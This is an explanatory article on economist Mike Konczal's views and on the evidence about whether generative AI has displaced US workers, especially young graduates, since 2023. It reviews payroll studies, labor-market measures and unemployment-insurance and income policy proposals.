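# Mike Konczal on generative AI and jobs since 2023

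## Who Mike Konczal is and how he reads the job market

Mike Konczal is an American writer on economic policy who has worked in finance, at a progressive think tank and in the Biden White House. He is now Senior Director of Policy and Research at the Economic Security Project (ESP), an advocacy group. He writes about the American economy and who gains from it, including whether generative AI, the software that writes text and code on request, is already taking people's jobs. Economists, employers and politicians have argued over that question since 2023. Economists call it displacement when a worker loses a job, or an employer doesn't offer one it otherwise would have, because a machine now does the work.

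Konczal has made no traceable public statement on how generative AI has affected jobs since 2023. He has discussed the job market in general, and in his view the United States was close to full employment in mid-2025. That bears indirectly on AI, because if it were displacing workers on a large scale, the effect should appear in the employment figures, though where and how soon would depend a good deal on the figure used.

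### Career and public statements

Konczal grew up in Chicago and worked as a financial engineer before joining the Roosevelt Institute, a think tank. According to its biography of him, he became a director there and focused on economics, inequality and the role of public power in a democracy. He wrote *Freedom From the Market* and, with the economist Joseph Stiglitz, *Rewriting the Rules of the American Economy*. At some point between January 2021 and January 2025, he then served in the Biden administration as Special Assistant for Economic Policy to the President at the National Economic Council, the White House office that coordinates economic policy. By May 2026 he held his present post at ESP.

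Konczal comments often on the American economy. The Roosevelt Institute calls him a sought-after commentator, and he has appeared on CNN, MSNBC and the radio program *All Things Considered*. Three of his more recent appearances dealt mainly with taxes, inflation and the national debt. On The Jacob Shapiro Podcast, in an undated episode that covered the 2025 tax act, he discussed Biden's economic agenda and what a "pro-worker" economy would mean. The Economic Security Project lists a Bloomberg interview with him about inflation on May 1, 2026. On May 14, he spoke at a House subcommittee's roundtable on the national debt, by far the fullest of the three appearances. *Testimony of Mike Konczal Before the House Oversight Subcommittee on Economic Growth* (2026) mentions AI once, in a complaint about federal pressure on companies, where he criticizes the Defense Department for designating the AI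 developer Anthropic a supply-chain risk. We would hardly expect a witness at a roundtable on debt to raise AI and hiring, so we can infer very little from his silence on it.

The organizations Konczal has worked for lean in different directions, so their views are a poor guide to his. The Economic Security Project's April 2026 brief, *Ideas for Shared Economic Prosperity in the AI Transition* (2026), cited preliminary research suggesting that AI may already be displacing entry-level workers, but granted that nobody knows how many workers it will affect. The group's *Will AI Make Work Obsolete?* (2026) describes a debate that February in which its chair, the Facebook co-founder Chris Hughes, argued the "No" side. The Roosevelt Institute, where Konczal used to work, was more doubtful about the damage so far. Its June post, *The AI Job-Pocalypse Hasn’t Happened, but the Youth Unemployment Crisis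 Is Already Here* (2026), looked for other causes of young people's trouble. Konczal's name is not on the brief or the post.

### "Near full employment"

Full employment means that nearly everyone who wants a job can soon find one. In his testimony, Konczal used this idea to criticize the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the tax and spending law of July 2025. He said Congress passed it "at a moment of near full employment with elevated interest rates", when it had a chance to bring revenue and spending back into line. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the law would instead add $3.4 trillion to deficits over ten years. His argument seems to rest on the familiar case for countercyclical budgets, which is that a government should borrow in a slump, when its spending can put idle people to work, and repair its finances when few people are idle.

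So the claim about jobs is a premise, stated in half a sentence without a figure. But someone who thinks the country was near full employment in mid-2025 can't also think that AI had by then put a large part of the workforce out of work. He could consistently think that it had displaced people in a few occupations, or that it had stopped some firms from hiring beginners.

Advocates of full employment usually also value it because it increases labor power, which is workers' ability to obtain better pay and conditions through unions, law or the option of another job. A worker who can easily find another job can refuse a bad offer or quit, and the employer has to take that into account when setting pay. On this reasoning, AI could hurt even people who keep their jobs, because their bargaining position would weaken if it reduced the number of other jobs they could move to.

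Konczal's testimony also shows that he does not equate having a job with being secure. The 2025 law requires some people to prove they work a set number of hours to keep Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, or SNAP, which helps them buy food. He cited research from the Hamilton Project, an economic policy group, which found that most recipients subject to such rules are already in the labor force, and that more than a third will fall below the required hours from time to time. He blamed the unpredictable scheduling common in service work: "Workers shouldn’t lose health care because their employers cut their hours." The headline unemployment rate would not reflect these lost hours, because government statisticians count a person with a few hours of paid work a week as employed. A broader monthly rate, U-6, does count people who want full-time work but have only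 part-time hours, including those whose employers cut their hours.

Americans were far angrier about the economy in 2026 than in 2024, which Konczal attributed to accelerating inflation and cuts in programs that families rely on, not to a shortage of jobs. For businesses, he stressed uncertainty about federal policy. An index of that uncertainty reached its highest readings on record in 2025, and he argued that no chief executive deciding on a capital investment could be confident about the next year. He did not extend the point to hiring, but a firm unsure about building a plant is probably also unsure about staffing it, and weak hiring for that reason would have nothing to do with AI.

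### Four ways to measure a job market

Whether "near full employment" was a fair description depends on the measure. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, the federal agency that produces the main figures, surveys households every month and sorts adults into those who work (*E*), those who have no job but are looking for one (*U*), and those who do neither (*N*). The first two groups make up the labor force. Three rates follow:

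- The unemployment rate is *U* / (*E* + *U*), people looking for work as a share of everyone working or looking.
- The participation rate is (*E* + *U*) / (*E* + *U* + *N*), the share of the population that is working or looking.
- The employment rate is *E* / (*E* + *U* + *N*), the share of the population that has a job.

The hires rate comes from a separate survey of employers. It is the number of people hired in a month as a share of total employment.

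The unemployment rate gets most of the attention, but it has a well-known weakness in that it leaves out people who give up looking for work. *AI and Young-adult Jobs*, from the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a research organization, gives this as its main objection to blaming AI for graduates' troubles based on that rate alone. In a population of 100 where 80 people work, 8 look for work and 12 do neither, the unemployment rate is 8/88, or 9.1%. If 4 of the 8 job seekers stop looking, the rate falls to 4.8%, almost the same as the 4.5% it would reach if those 4 found jobs.

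| | Working | Looking | Neither | Unemployment rate | Participation rate | Employment rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80 | 8 | 12 | 9.1% | 88% | 80% |
| Four stop looking | 80 | 4 | 16 | 4.8% | 84% | 80% |
| Four find jobs | 84 | 4 | 12 | 4.5% | 88% | 84% |

Unemployment roughly halves in both cases, but in one of them nobody has found a job. The employment rate shows the difference. Unemployment can also mislead in the other direction by rising when the job market improves, because discouraged people who start looking again count as unemployed until they find work.

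July 2026 resembled the second row. The Center for American Progress (2026), a progressive think tank, noted that the economy lost 23,000 jobs that month while the unemployment rate fell to 4.1%, partly because 264,000 people left the labor force.

November 2026 looked similar at first. Employers cut 6,000 jobs where forecasters had expected them to add 90,000, according to AP's *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026), yet unemployment fell. But Guy Berger (2026), in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*, argued that the labor force was probably not shrinking and that commentators were wrong to dismiss the good news. Unemployment stood at 4.03%, its lowest since January 2025, and the employment rate for people of prime working age (25 to 54) held at 80.70%. Unemployment can fall while employers cut jobs partly because the job count comes from employers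 and the unemployment rate from households, so the two can diverge in any one month. Population growth also matters, because an economy that gains few new workers needs few new jobs to keep everyone employed. Berger, linking to a Brookings Institution update on immigration, thinks that in a few years a loss of 6,000 jobs might even count as a strong month. He expects unemployment to keep falling into early 2027 with little growth in employment.

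This makes a small or negative job count weak evidence of displacement. Konczal's description fits the unemployment rate reasonably well, but it fits less well with the Roosevelt Institute's statement a month after his testimony that job growth in 2025 had been especially weak, and weaker than reported at the time.

The hires rate, which is the number of people hired in a month as a share of total employment, shows how both can be true. 6abc's *Is AI to blame for hiring woes faced by college graduates?* reports federal data putting the rate at 3.5% in March 2026, down about a fifth from 4.4% four years earlier. Unemployment can stay low despite such a drop as long as few people lose the jobs they have.

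The unemployment rate can stay the same while finding a job takes longer. In a simple model that leaves out people entering or quitting the labor force, a share *s* of workers lose their jobs each month and a share *f* of the unemployed find one. Unemployment then settles at *s* / (*s* + *f*). If *s* is 1% and *f* is 24%, unemployment is 4% and a job seeker waits a little over four months on average. If both shares fall by a quarter, to 0.75% and 18%, unemployment is still 4%, but the average wait rises to more than five and a half months. Nearly everyone who wants a job has one in either case, but in the second, job seekers no longer find work "soon," as the definition of full employment requires.

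People with steady jobs may hardly notice the difference, but someone looking for a first job will. The difference also matters for AI, because displacement includes jobs that employers never offer, which layoff figures don't count. If firms were using AI in place of new recruits, one would expect to see it in the hires rate, combined with the effects of everything else that makes employers reluctant to hire.

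## Is AI the reason young graduates struggle to find work?

Konczal has no traceable position on this question, so the claims here are other people's. The popular argument is that AI caused young graduates' prospects to worsen, because the decline came after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the jobs graduates tend to go into have high AI exposure (AI could do or speed up many of the tasks). Many graduates find this convincing. OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026) cites a ZipRecruiter survey in which 47% of graduates said AI had already affected hiring in their field.

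Both premises are roughly true, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because other things also changed for employers in 2022. Most of the economists involved accept that AI may have had some effect. They disagree about how large it was, and about whether young graduates' difficulties began too early for AI to have caused them.

### Trouble beyond the graduates

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York tracks recent graduates, aged 22 to 27 with a bachelor's degree or higher. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the bank put unemployment at 5.6% for this group and 4.2% for all workers. Torsten Slok, an economist at the investment firm Apollo, dates the divergence between young graduates and everyone else to about April 2022, some months before ChatGPT's release. Employ America, a policy research group, says graduates' outcomes had already been slipping relative to other workers' for years.

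ChatGPT can't have caused a gap that opened before its release, but the gap could still have widened later for a new reason. The early start is therefore better evidence of how the problem began than of what is causing it now.

Comparing graduates with other young people is a better test. If AI were the main cause, unemployment should not have risen among young people whose work AI can't do. In its *Class of 2026* series, the Economic Policy Institute (EPI), a think tank that studies workers' pay and conditions, found that unemployment had risen over three years for young people both with and without degrees, although those without are much less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI. The Roosevelt Institute pointed to weak summer hiring of teenagers, which AI seems unlikely to explain in jobs such as lifeguarding. But EIG noted that over two years, unemployment rose more among graduates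 than among young workers without degrees. So young people in general seem to face one problem and graduates an additional one, and AI is a possible cause mainly of the additional problem.

Two further comparisons are weaker than they look. EPI found that 85% of young graduates work in occupations that have grown strongly in recent years, but an occupation can grow while employers stop recruiting beginners into it. Employ America observed that the college majors most exposed to AI, many of them in science and engineering, do not consistently have the worst unemployment. But a major only loosely predicts a graduate's job, and a history graduate may well apply for the sort of office work that AI does best. Going further requires monthly data on people's ages and actual occupations.

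### The Stanford payroll study

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses data of that kind from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other firms. The main sample follows a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month. The three Stanford economists matched job titles to standard occupations, ranked the occupations by a published score of AI exposure, and divided them into five groups, or quintiles. Then they counted the workers of each age in each group.

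Across all ages, they found no sign of widespread displacement. Employment in the sample grew by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three.

The study's headline number, 19%, comes from these two figures. Suppose each group starts with 1,000 young workers. The exposed group ends with 890 and the less exposed group with 1,100. If the exposed group had kept pace, it would also have 1,100, so it is about 19% short. This decline is relative, and a little under half of it comes from growth in the less exposed group. It does not mean that 19% of young people's exposed jobs disappeared.

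Overall employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the sample fell by 1.9%. About 57% of them worked in exposed occupations at the start, so an 11% fall in those occupations reduced the group's total employment by roughly 6 points. Growth in other occupations offset about 4 of those points. The overall decline is still a poor result, since employment grew in every older age group, by as much as 11% for people aged 35 to 40.

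A relative decline can also count the same person twice. Suppose 100 young people would have taken exposed jobs and 100 would have taken other jobs, but 10 of the first group take other jobs instead. The groups now number 90 and 110, a relative decline of 18%, yet the unemployment rate is unchanged. AI could still have displaced those 10, in the sense that they may have lost the careers they trained for. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that such movement did not fully offset the losses in exposed occupations, but the figures don't show how much movement there was.

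### What the estimate depends on

The 19% is simple arithmetic on headcounts. The authors also ran a regression, which compares occupations while holding other characteristics constant, and its results are a separate set of numbers. For each age group it has the form

Δ = *a* + *b*₂*Q*₂ + *b*₃*Q*₃ + *b*₄*Q*₄ + *b*₅*Q*₅ + controls + error,

where Δ is the percentage change in an occupation's employment and each *Q* equals 1 if the occupation belongs to that exposure quintile and 0 otherwise. The coefficient *b*₅ is then the difference between the most exposed fifth and the least exposed fifth. For ages 22 to 25 it came out as follows, in percentage points:

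| Characteristics held constant | Firms observed since 2018 | Firms observed since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | −19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Working from home | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Share of college graduates | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| All three | −8.0 | −5.1 |

Controlling for education cuts the estimate by half or more. In the sample of firms going back to 2021, the remaining estimate is not statistically distinguishable from zero. With all three controls, this is true of both samples.

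Something other than AI may have hurt educated young workers, such as the disruption of their schooling during the pandemic, in which case the smaller estimates are nearer the truth. Or AI may be best at the written-down knowledge that colleges teach, in which case controlling for education would remove part of the effect being measured. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two estimates as the ends of a range. Statistics alone won't settle which explanation is right, because exposure to AI and education overlap so heavily. In the least exposed fifth of occupations, none has more than 35% graduates.

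They also looked separately at occupations with many graduates and with few. Where more than 70% of workers have degrees, young people's employment fell in general, with only small differences between more and less exposed occupations. Where fewer than 30% have degrees, the split was clear. The most exposed occupations shrank and the least exposed grew, and the pattern extended to workers up to age 30. The link with AI exposure is therefore weakest in the jobs that graduates mostly want, which fits poorly with the popular argument. Young people without degrees are also not a clean comparison group for EPI's purpose, since some of them work in quite exposed jobs, such as bank teller or receptionist.

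The best evidence that AI is a cause comes from how people use it. Anthropic publishes data on which tasks users bring to its model Claude, and on whether they hand the task over or work on it with the model. Brynjolfsson and colleagues included both kinds of use, along with the overall amount, in one regression. They found that an increase of one standard deviation (a typical difference between occupations) in handing tasks over went with a fall in employment of about 10% at ages 22 to 25 and about 4% at 26 to 30, with small and statistically insignificant effects at older ages. Collaborative use was not associated with falling employment. A general slump in office work would not obviously produce this pattern. The decline was also steepest in the states where people use Claude most, and dropping computer occupations hardly changed the results, so the pattern is not limited to programmers.

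The gap came from hiring, and few of these young people lost a job they already had. Separations, which include both layoffs and resignations, became rarer after 2022, and for young people the drop was no smaller in highly exposed work than in work with little exposure. However, a study of unemployment insurance claims in California found suggestive signs of higher layoff rates among exposed college-educated workers. Base salaries, which leave out bonuses and stock, changed little.

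### From ADP's clients to the whole country

ADP's clients are larger than the average American firm, and the sample overrepresents AI-exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore compared it with the American Community Survey, a large household survey by the Census Bureau. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13.2 points in the payroll data but only 2.2 points in the survey, where the confidence interval includes zero.

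In professional, information and financial services, the two sources show similar gaps, at 23.1 and 21.3 points. They differ in education, health and public administration, where the survey shows the most exposed occupations doing much better than the least exposed. Some of this difference may come from the Census Bureau's revised estimates of immigration, which make it hard to compare headcounts across years. The survey's overall gap grows to 4.7 points when respondents are counted without weights, still far below ADP's. The data seem to support the conclusion that young people's employment fell in exposed white-collar work, but not the use of the 19% figure for the whole country.

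Government records of employers and their workers give some support. Tucker, an economist at the Census Bureau, sorted combinations of industry and state by AI exposure. Among workers aged 22 to 24, employment in the most exposed fifth fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT appeared, but stayed stable in less exposed industries. Here too, the cause was a drop in hiring. The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but Tucker attributes this to a smaller base of employment. For example, if a firm used to hire 100 people a year for a staff of 1,000 and now hires 88 for a staff of 880, its hiring rate is still 10%, but it has 12 fewer openings a year.

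Atkinson and Yamco (2026) of the Dallas Fed likewise found a correlation between exposure and falling employment only among younger workers, in *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*. They inferred that AI had only slightly affected the overall unemployment rate so far. One would expect a slight effect, since people aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample.

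### Timing, interest rates and the hiring slump

Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), economists at Google, which has a stake in the answer, argued in *Looking for the Ladder* that the decline came too soon for AI to be the cause. In software engineering and customer service, the two occupations that an earlier version of the Stanford study used as examples, almost half of the fall in young people's employment had happened by June 2023. For AI to be responsible, firms across the country would have had to decide within months of ChatGPT's release that it could replace junior staff, then install the systems, secure their data, redesign the work and change their staffing. Interest rates are a more ordinary possible explanation. They began rising in March 2022, and when borrowing is expensive, firms tend to put off expanding, which is when they would hire beginners.

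Brynjolfsson and colleagues replied earlier in 2026 with a note, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, and tested the interest-rate explanation again in the August version of their study. Occupations sensitive to interest rates, such as those in construction, tend to have low AI exposure, and controlling for that sensitivity barely changes the estimate in their main regression sample. This result is not decisive, because the sensitivity scores come from rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflect industries that make goods. Brynjolfsson and colleagues concede that the scores may not capture how the 2022 rate increases affected office work.

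Their better argument is that the gap kept growing. By the simple headcount measure, it was 15% in July 2025 and 19% in June 2026, well after interest rates had stabilized and begun to fall. A return to normal after the pandemic doesn't explain it either. Exposed occupations boomed in 2020, gaining about 13 points on the least exposed, and had lost that gain by late 2022. The decline should have stopped there, but it continued for roughly another 17 points.

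None of this fully answers the objection about the first months. Tucker's finding that hiring fell immediately after ChatGPT's release confirms an early drop but doesn't explain its speed. Firms might have stopped recruiting because they expected AI to do the work soon, which takes much less preparation than using it. But in that case AI was not yet doing the work, and it would be premature to call the drop displacement. It seems most reasonable to attribute much of the early drop to other causes and to take AI more seriously as an explanation for the later decline. Even by the Google economists' count, more than half of the decline came after June 2023.

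Remote work is another possible cause, since beginners may be harder to train at a distance. Other researchers, using social media profiles and job postings, found that remote work accounts for much of the apparent link with AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed the same method as closely as they could with payroll records and still found the link, so the different data may explain the disagreement.

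Job openings are also scarce in general, as the low hires rate shows. EPI considers this a key driver of young graduates' trouble finding work and stresses that hiring is low across industries, not only in those that employ many of them. The information sector, supposedly among the most exposed to AI, employs just 2.3% of young graduates.

A hiring slump could produce something like the Stanford pattern without AI. Jobs exposed to AI more often require a degree, so more people enter them at 22 or later, and a hiring freeze would show up most at those ages. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that they see a similar divergence in jobs that need no degree, and among 18-to-21-year-olds. Their figures for that younger group are volatile, but the reply is fair. The slump explains why young people in general are struggling, but it doesn't explain as well why those in exposed occupations are struggling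 more.

In *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers*, St. Louis Fed economists William Rodgers and Alice Kassens concluded that the business cycle is the main factor but that AI also matters. According to CIO Dive, they linked about one-third of the rise in unemployment among 18-to-24-year-olds to growing demand for AI skills, and found no comparable deterioration at ages 25 to 64.

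Rodgers and Kassens measured AI by counting job advertisements that ask for skills such as machine learning, so that third is not the share of jobs lost to machines. On their account, AI hurts beginners by raising what employers require of them, but those employers are still hiring people. This differs from displacement and would call for a different remedy. One therefore can't add their one-third to the Stanford estimate, or use either figure to check the other.

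The monthly job figures add little evidence that AI is to blame. In July 2026, according to Fortune (2026), the largest cuts included 50,000 jobs at local public schools, 26,000 at restaurants and bars and 19,000 at retailers, where AI is not the most obvious cause. Restaurants and shops employ many young people, so losses like these would help explain why those without degrees are struggling too. According to *What is really happening to jobs?*, from Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR), AI's effect on total employment is probably small, but AI may account for part of new graduates' difficulties. OPB quotes Brynjolfsson making a similar point: "AI is not the whole story, but it’s part of the story".

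### Konczal's claims beside the newer figures

Konczal's remark that the country was near full employment in mid-2025 holds up reasonably well. Payroll data through June 2026 show no broad displacement that the national unemployment rate could have missed. The July 2026 data were less reassuring, with the participation rate falling to 61.4%, its lowest since February 2021, but a figure from a year later can't show that he was wrong about 2025. However, his remark was about the whole economy, and it fits young workers poorly. By July 2025, those in exposed occupations were already 15% behind their peers on the Stanford measure.

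It is still unclear whether the policy uncertainty Konczal described also held back hiring. If it did, it could help explain why openings stayed scarce in 2025 and 2026. It can't explain a decline that began in 2022 or 2023, and it doesn't explain why an uncertain employer would turn away a young receptionist sooner than a young home health aide.

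## What policy should do about AI and jobs

Konczal wants full employment, more labor power, broader social insurance and regular cash for families because essentials cost too much and recessions do lasting damage. He has no traceable statement tying any of these policies to jobs lost to AI, but his colleagues at the Economic Security Project and economists elsewhere do make that connection. Some of those economists would start with unemployment insurance, the joint federal and state program that pays part of lost wages for a limited time after a layoff. But unemployment insurance does least for people who have never had a job, and most of the evidence of displacement so far is that employers are hiring fewer young people.

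### What Konczal recommends

Konczal set out his approach most fully in *The Affordability Framework* (Chao and Konczal 2025), a report with his colleague Becky Chao. They attribute Americans' difficulty in paying for essentials to "broken markets" and "broken incomes." Broken markets are those in which companies or zoning rules restrict supply, too few customers live nearby to support a service such as a rural hospital, or hidden fees keep buyers from comparing prices. Broken incomes means that people lack money when they need it, even where markets work well. They may be too young to earn much, retired, badly paid, or affected by a recession or a burst of inflation.

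Job loss falls under broken incomes. Chao and Konczal cite research showing that workers who lose their jobs in deep downturns can lose the equivalent of two to three years' pay over their careers, and that graduating into a recession lowers earnings for 10 to 15 years. They argue that no family can insure itself against such risks, so the public should do it. They favor automatic stabilizers, programs such as unemployment benefits whose spending rises automatically when the economy weakens. The argument doesn't depend on why a job disappeared, so it would cover workers displaced by AI. But the estimates of lost earnings come from periods when few employers were hiring, so they might not apply to those workers. Someone who loses a job in a strong labor market may recover sooner.

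The framework also supports full employment and labor power. Chao and Konczal cite an EPI analysis in which the median wage rose about 29% after inflation between 1979 and 2024, while productivity rose about 83%. Nearly all of the wage growth came in 1996–2002 and 2014–2024, when unemployment was low for years at a time. They also say weaker unions have held pay down, and they don't want the government to fight inflation simply by letting unemployment rise. They discuss AI mainly as a cause of higher rents, through landlords' pricing software, and higher electricity bills, through data centers. They come closest to discussing AI's effect on jobs when they object to algorithms that pay rideshare drivers and nurses varying amounts, but that concerns people who have work.

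Chao and Konczal don't rank these causes. In an interview for Vox's *The buzzy word that Democrats have pinned their hopes on* (2025), Konczal welcomed disagreement about which matters most. When Vox asked when the government should guarantee something and when it should just make it cheaper, he answered, "It depends." Matt Bruenig, who founded the left-wing People's Policy Project, told Vox that the distribution of income matters far more than anything else on the list. That seems right, at least for people out of work, since lower prices do little for someone without a paycheck.

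In his May 2026 testimony, Konczal called for expanding the monthly Child Tax Credit, a cash benefit for parents. He also objected to the paperwork that the 2025 tax law requires of people on Medicaid and other programs, which he called a "time tax," and cited a Congressional Budget Office estimate that more than 10 million people will lose health coverage under the law. He blamed tax cuts for the budget shortfall, in response to claims that the country can't afford its social programs. In 2012, the budget office expected federal revenue to reach 21.6% of GDP in 2025, but it came to 17.2%, while spending on programs was slightly below the forecast. He was speaking about the national debt, but the point also applies to funding any plan for displaced workers.

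### The Economic Security Project's proposals on AI

Konczal wrote neither of the Economic Security Project's two 2026 papers on the AI transition. Chao is the only named author of the April 9 brief. *Five places to start on the AI transition*, published on April 30, is by the group's executive director, Taylor Jo Isenberg, and quotes Konczal only on tax cuts. Konczal also took no part in the February debate on whether AI will make work obsolete. In that debate, the group's chair, Chris Hughes, and Rumman Chowdhury, a former U.S. science envoy for AI, argued against Andrew Yang, a former presidential candidate, and Simon Johnson, a Nobel Prize-winning economist at MIT.

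Chao's brief mostly offers ideas for further study. For people who lose work, she proposes getting more of them to claim unemployment insurance, separating health insurance from employment, and guaranteeing them a minimum income through cash payments. A four-day week might spread the remaining work among more people, though she grants that it could cut their pay. She would have employers disclose how they use AI to monitor staff, and would regulate the algorithms that set pay and schedules.

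Other proposals concern who gains from AI. Chao cites research by Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo, who found that the tax code encourages companies to buy machines and software instead of employing people. Taxing capital more heavily relative to labor would weaken that incentive. She also raises an "AI dividend," modeled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil and gas royalties and pays residents from the returns. Isenberg, in a shorter piece that covers many of the same ideas, writes that ESP will first pursue "no-regret ideas," including cash for people moving between jobs, stronger antitrust laws and tax reform.

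### The case for acting before the evidence is in

The "no-regret" argument starts from the premise that nobody knows how many jobs AI will eliminate, or whose. The economist Martha Gimbel accepts this in The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI*, where she notes that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton suggested a decade ago that people should stop training as radiologists. The job is now more popular than ever, so a government that had subsidized radiologists' retraining would have wasted its money.

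The second premise is that some measures help workers whatever the cause of the job loss. A laid-off worker needs rent money whether the employer bought AI software or lost a big customer. With these measures, officials also don't have to establish the cause. Economists with payroll records for millions of people still disagree about how much of the decline in young people's employment is due to AI, so a state benefits office could hardly determine whether AI caused one applicant's layoff.

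From these premises, Gimbel concludes that the government should repair unemployment insurance before it builds anything specific to AI. *What happens to U.S. workers without access to Unemployment Insurance*, a column from the Washington research organization Equitable Growth, similarly calls better unemployment insurance a "no-regrets" investment. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) looked for policies that would make sense under both optimistic and alarming forecasts. It recommended better data and trials of job training and wage insurance, which replaces part of the lost pay when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job.

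The conclusion also requires that acting early has little downside if AI displaces few people. Unemployment insurance meets this condition fairly well because its spending depends on how many people lose their jobs. A four-day week or a rewritten tax code would change the economy whether or not AI displaced anyone, so "no-regret" is a generous description of some of the policies on ESP's list.

Solon and Gramm's *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition* rejects even the modest version, arguing that safety nets have failed before and could idle millions of workers. The evidence on unemployment benefits at their current level doesn't support this. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* cites a study of California records from 2000 to 2020 that found benefits had little effect on people's willingness to work. After North Carolina cut its benefits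 in 2013, workers ended up in lower-paid jobs that suited them less well. But these findings concern temporary and fairly small payments, so they can't show how people would respond to a large, permanent one.

### A laid-off worker and a graduate

Suppose a company replaces part of its customer service staff with a chatbot and lays off an agent who has worked there for three years. The agent should qualify for unemployment insurance because they lost the job through no fault of their own, earned enough over the usual 12-month period and are looking for work. A freelancer doing the same work would usually get nothing, because payroll taxes on employers fund the insurance and a freelancer has no employer.

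Workers who lose their jobs have to apply for unemployment benefits, and most don't. Chao's brief cites federal figures showing that only 26% of unemployed workers in 2022 had applied since leaving their last job. Equitable Growth attributes this partly to confusing rules and a complicated application.

How much the agent receives depends heavily on the state. Some states, including Florida and Arizona, replace less than 15% of average weekly wages, while reformers have proposed national rates of 50% or 75%. For someone who earned $1,000 a week, 50% for 26 weeks comes to $13,000, while 15% for 12 weeks comes to $1,800.

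Most states stop paying unemployment benefits after 26 weeks. Massachusetts pays for up to 30, but Florida, Kentucky and North Carolina pay for only 12. Whether that is long enough depends on how quickly people find work. If a share *f* of job seekers find work each month, the share still looking after *m* months is (1 − *f*)^*m*. The table uses the two job-finding rates from the earlier example, in which unemployment was 4% at both rates.

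| Job seekers who find work each month | Still looking after 12 weeks | Still looking after 26 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 47% | 19% |
| 18% | 58% | 30% |

When hiring slows, many more people run out of unemployment benefits, even if the unemployment rate doesn't move. A federal-state program can add 13 to 20 weeks of benefits, but only in states with high unemployment, and layoffs concentrated in a few occupations might never raise a state's rate enough to qualify. Congress has therefore had to pass temporary extensions nine times.

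In the recessions of 2001 and 2007–2009, many people used up their unemployment benefits before finding work, and their income and spending fell sharply unless they could turn to programs such as SNAP. Konczal's complaint about paperwork applies here, although he didn't make it about AI. The agent probably lost employer health insurance along with the job and may need Medicaid or SNAP, both of which the 2025 law makes harder to keep.

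Unemployment insurance pays nothing to a new 22-year-old graduate who has never held a job and can't find one because firms have stopped recruiting beginners. The graduate has no earnings record and hasn't been laid off, so raising benefits or extending them to 52 weeks wouldn't help. Konczal's expanded Child Tax Credit would help only if the graduate had a child. ESP's income floor is for "displaced workers," and it is unclear from Chao's brief whether that includes someone who was never hired.

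Equitable Growth discusses a jobseeker's allowance, which would help by paying a modest weekly sum to people who are looking for work but don't qualify for unemployment insurance, including those entering the labor market for the first time. Congress did something similar in 2020, when it temporarily opened unemployment insurance to self-employed and gig workers, and the share of unemployed people receiving benefits rose to as much as 88%. But results varied by state, from 90% in California to 25% in Florida, so a new federal benefit may achieve little in states that run it badly.

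An allowance would pay some of the graduate's bills but wouldn't supply the missing work experience. Gimbel thinks that young workers may be the most resilient, and cites research by James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross on the automation of telephone exchanges. The operators who lost their jobs suffered, while later generations of young people went into other occupations. Chao and Konczal's evidence on recession graduates is much less encouraging. That may be because the young women who would once have become operators could find other work, whereas recession graduates found few openings anywhere. The hires rate was low in early 2026, so today's graduates may be closer to the position of recession graduates. If so, Konczal's case for full employment applies to them more directly than his proposals on benefits.

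### When a temporary benefit isn't enough

Equitable Growth mainly objects that unemployment insurance was built for people between jobs. It helps them through a slump until employers hire again, but it can't retrain a worker whose whole occupation is shrinking. Gimbel replies that the program already exists in all 50 states and can respond wherever job losses occur. Both points are sound, and the two sides disagree less than it seems, since Equitable Growth also wants to strengthen the program and Gimbel agrees that it needs repair. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* argues that uncertainty doesn't justify failing to help workers now.

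EPI economists Bivens and Zipperer (2024) argue in *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* that this discussion blames technology too much. They attribute weak wage growth to employers' excessive power, which grew as unions declined and the minimum wage lost value. On this view, the best AI policy is to strengthen workers' bargaining position. Chao and Konczal agree about unions, though they don't apply the point to AI. Bargaining power could affect how a firm introduces AI and who gets the savings. It does less for graduates still looking for work, because a union contract mainly protects people the firm has already hired.

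The hardest case for policy is AI that can do almost any job more cheaply than a person. One reader of The Argument objected that unemployment insurance would then fail by design, since it ends after about half a year and requires people to look for jobs that don't exist. Without the time limit, the job search and the need for a previous job, it would become a universal basic income (UBI), regular cash for everyone. Another reader answered that the evidence doesn't make this future likely. That is a good reason not to start paying a UBI today, but governments should still have a plan in case it happens.

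Cost is the obvious difficulty. Paying $1,000 a month to roughly 270 million American adults would take about $3.2 trillion a year before any offsetting taxes or cuts, nearly as much as the 2025 tax law adds to deficits over a decade. The money would probably have to come from whoever owned the machines. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) examines scenarios in which jobs disappear and a larger share of income goes to capital, and considers how the government might tax capital or change who owns it. Chao's AI dividend is a related idea, but a dividend large enough to live on would require a far larger fund than Alaska's.

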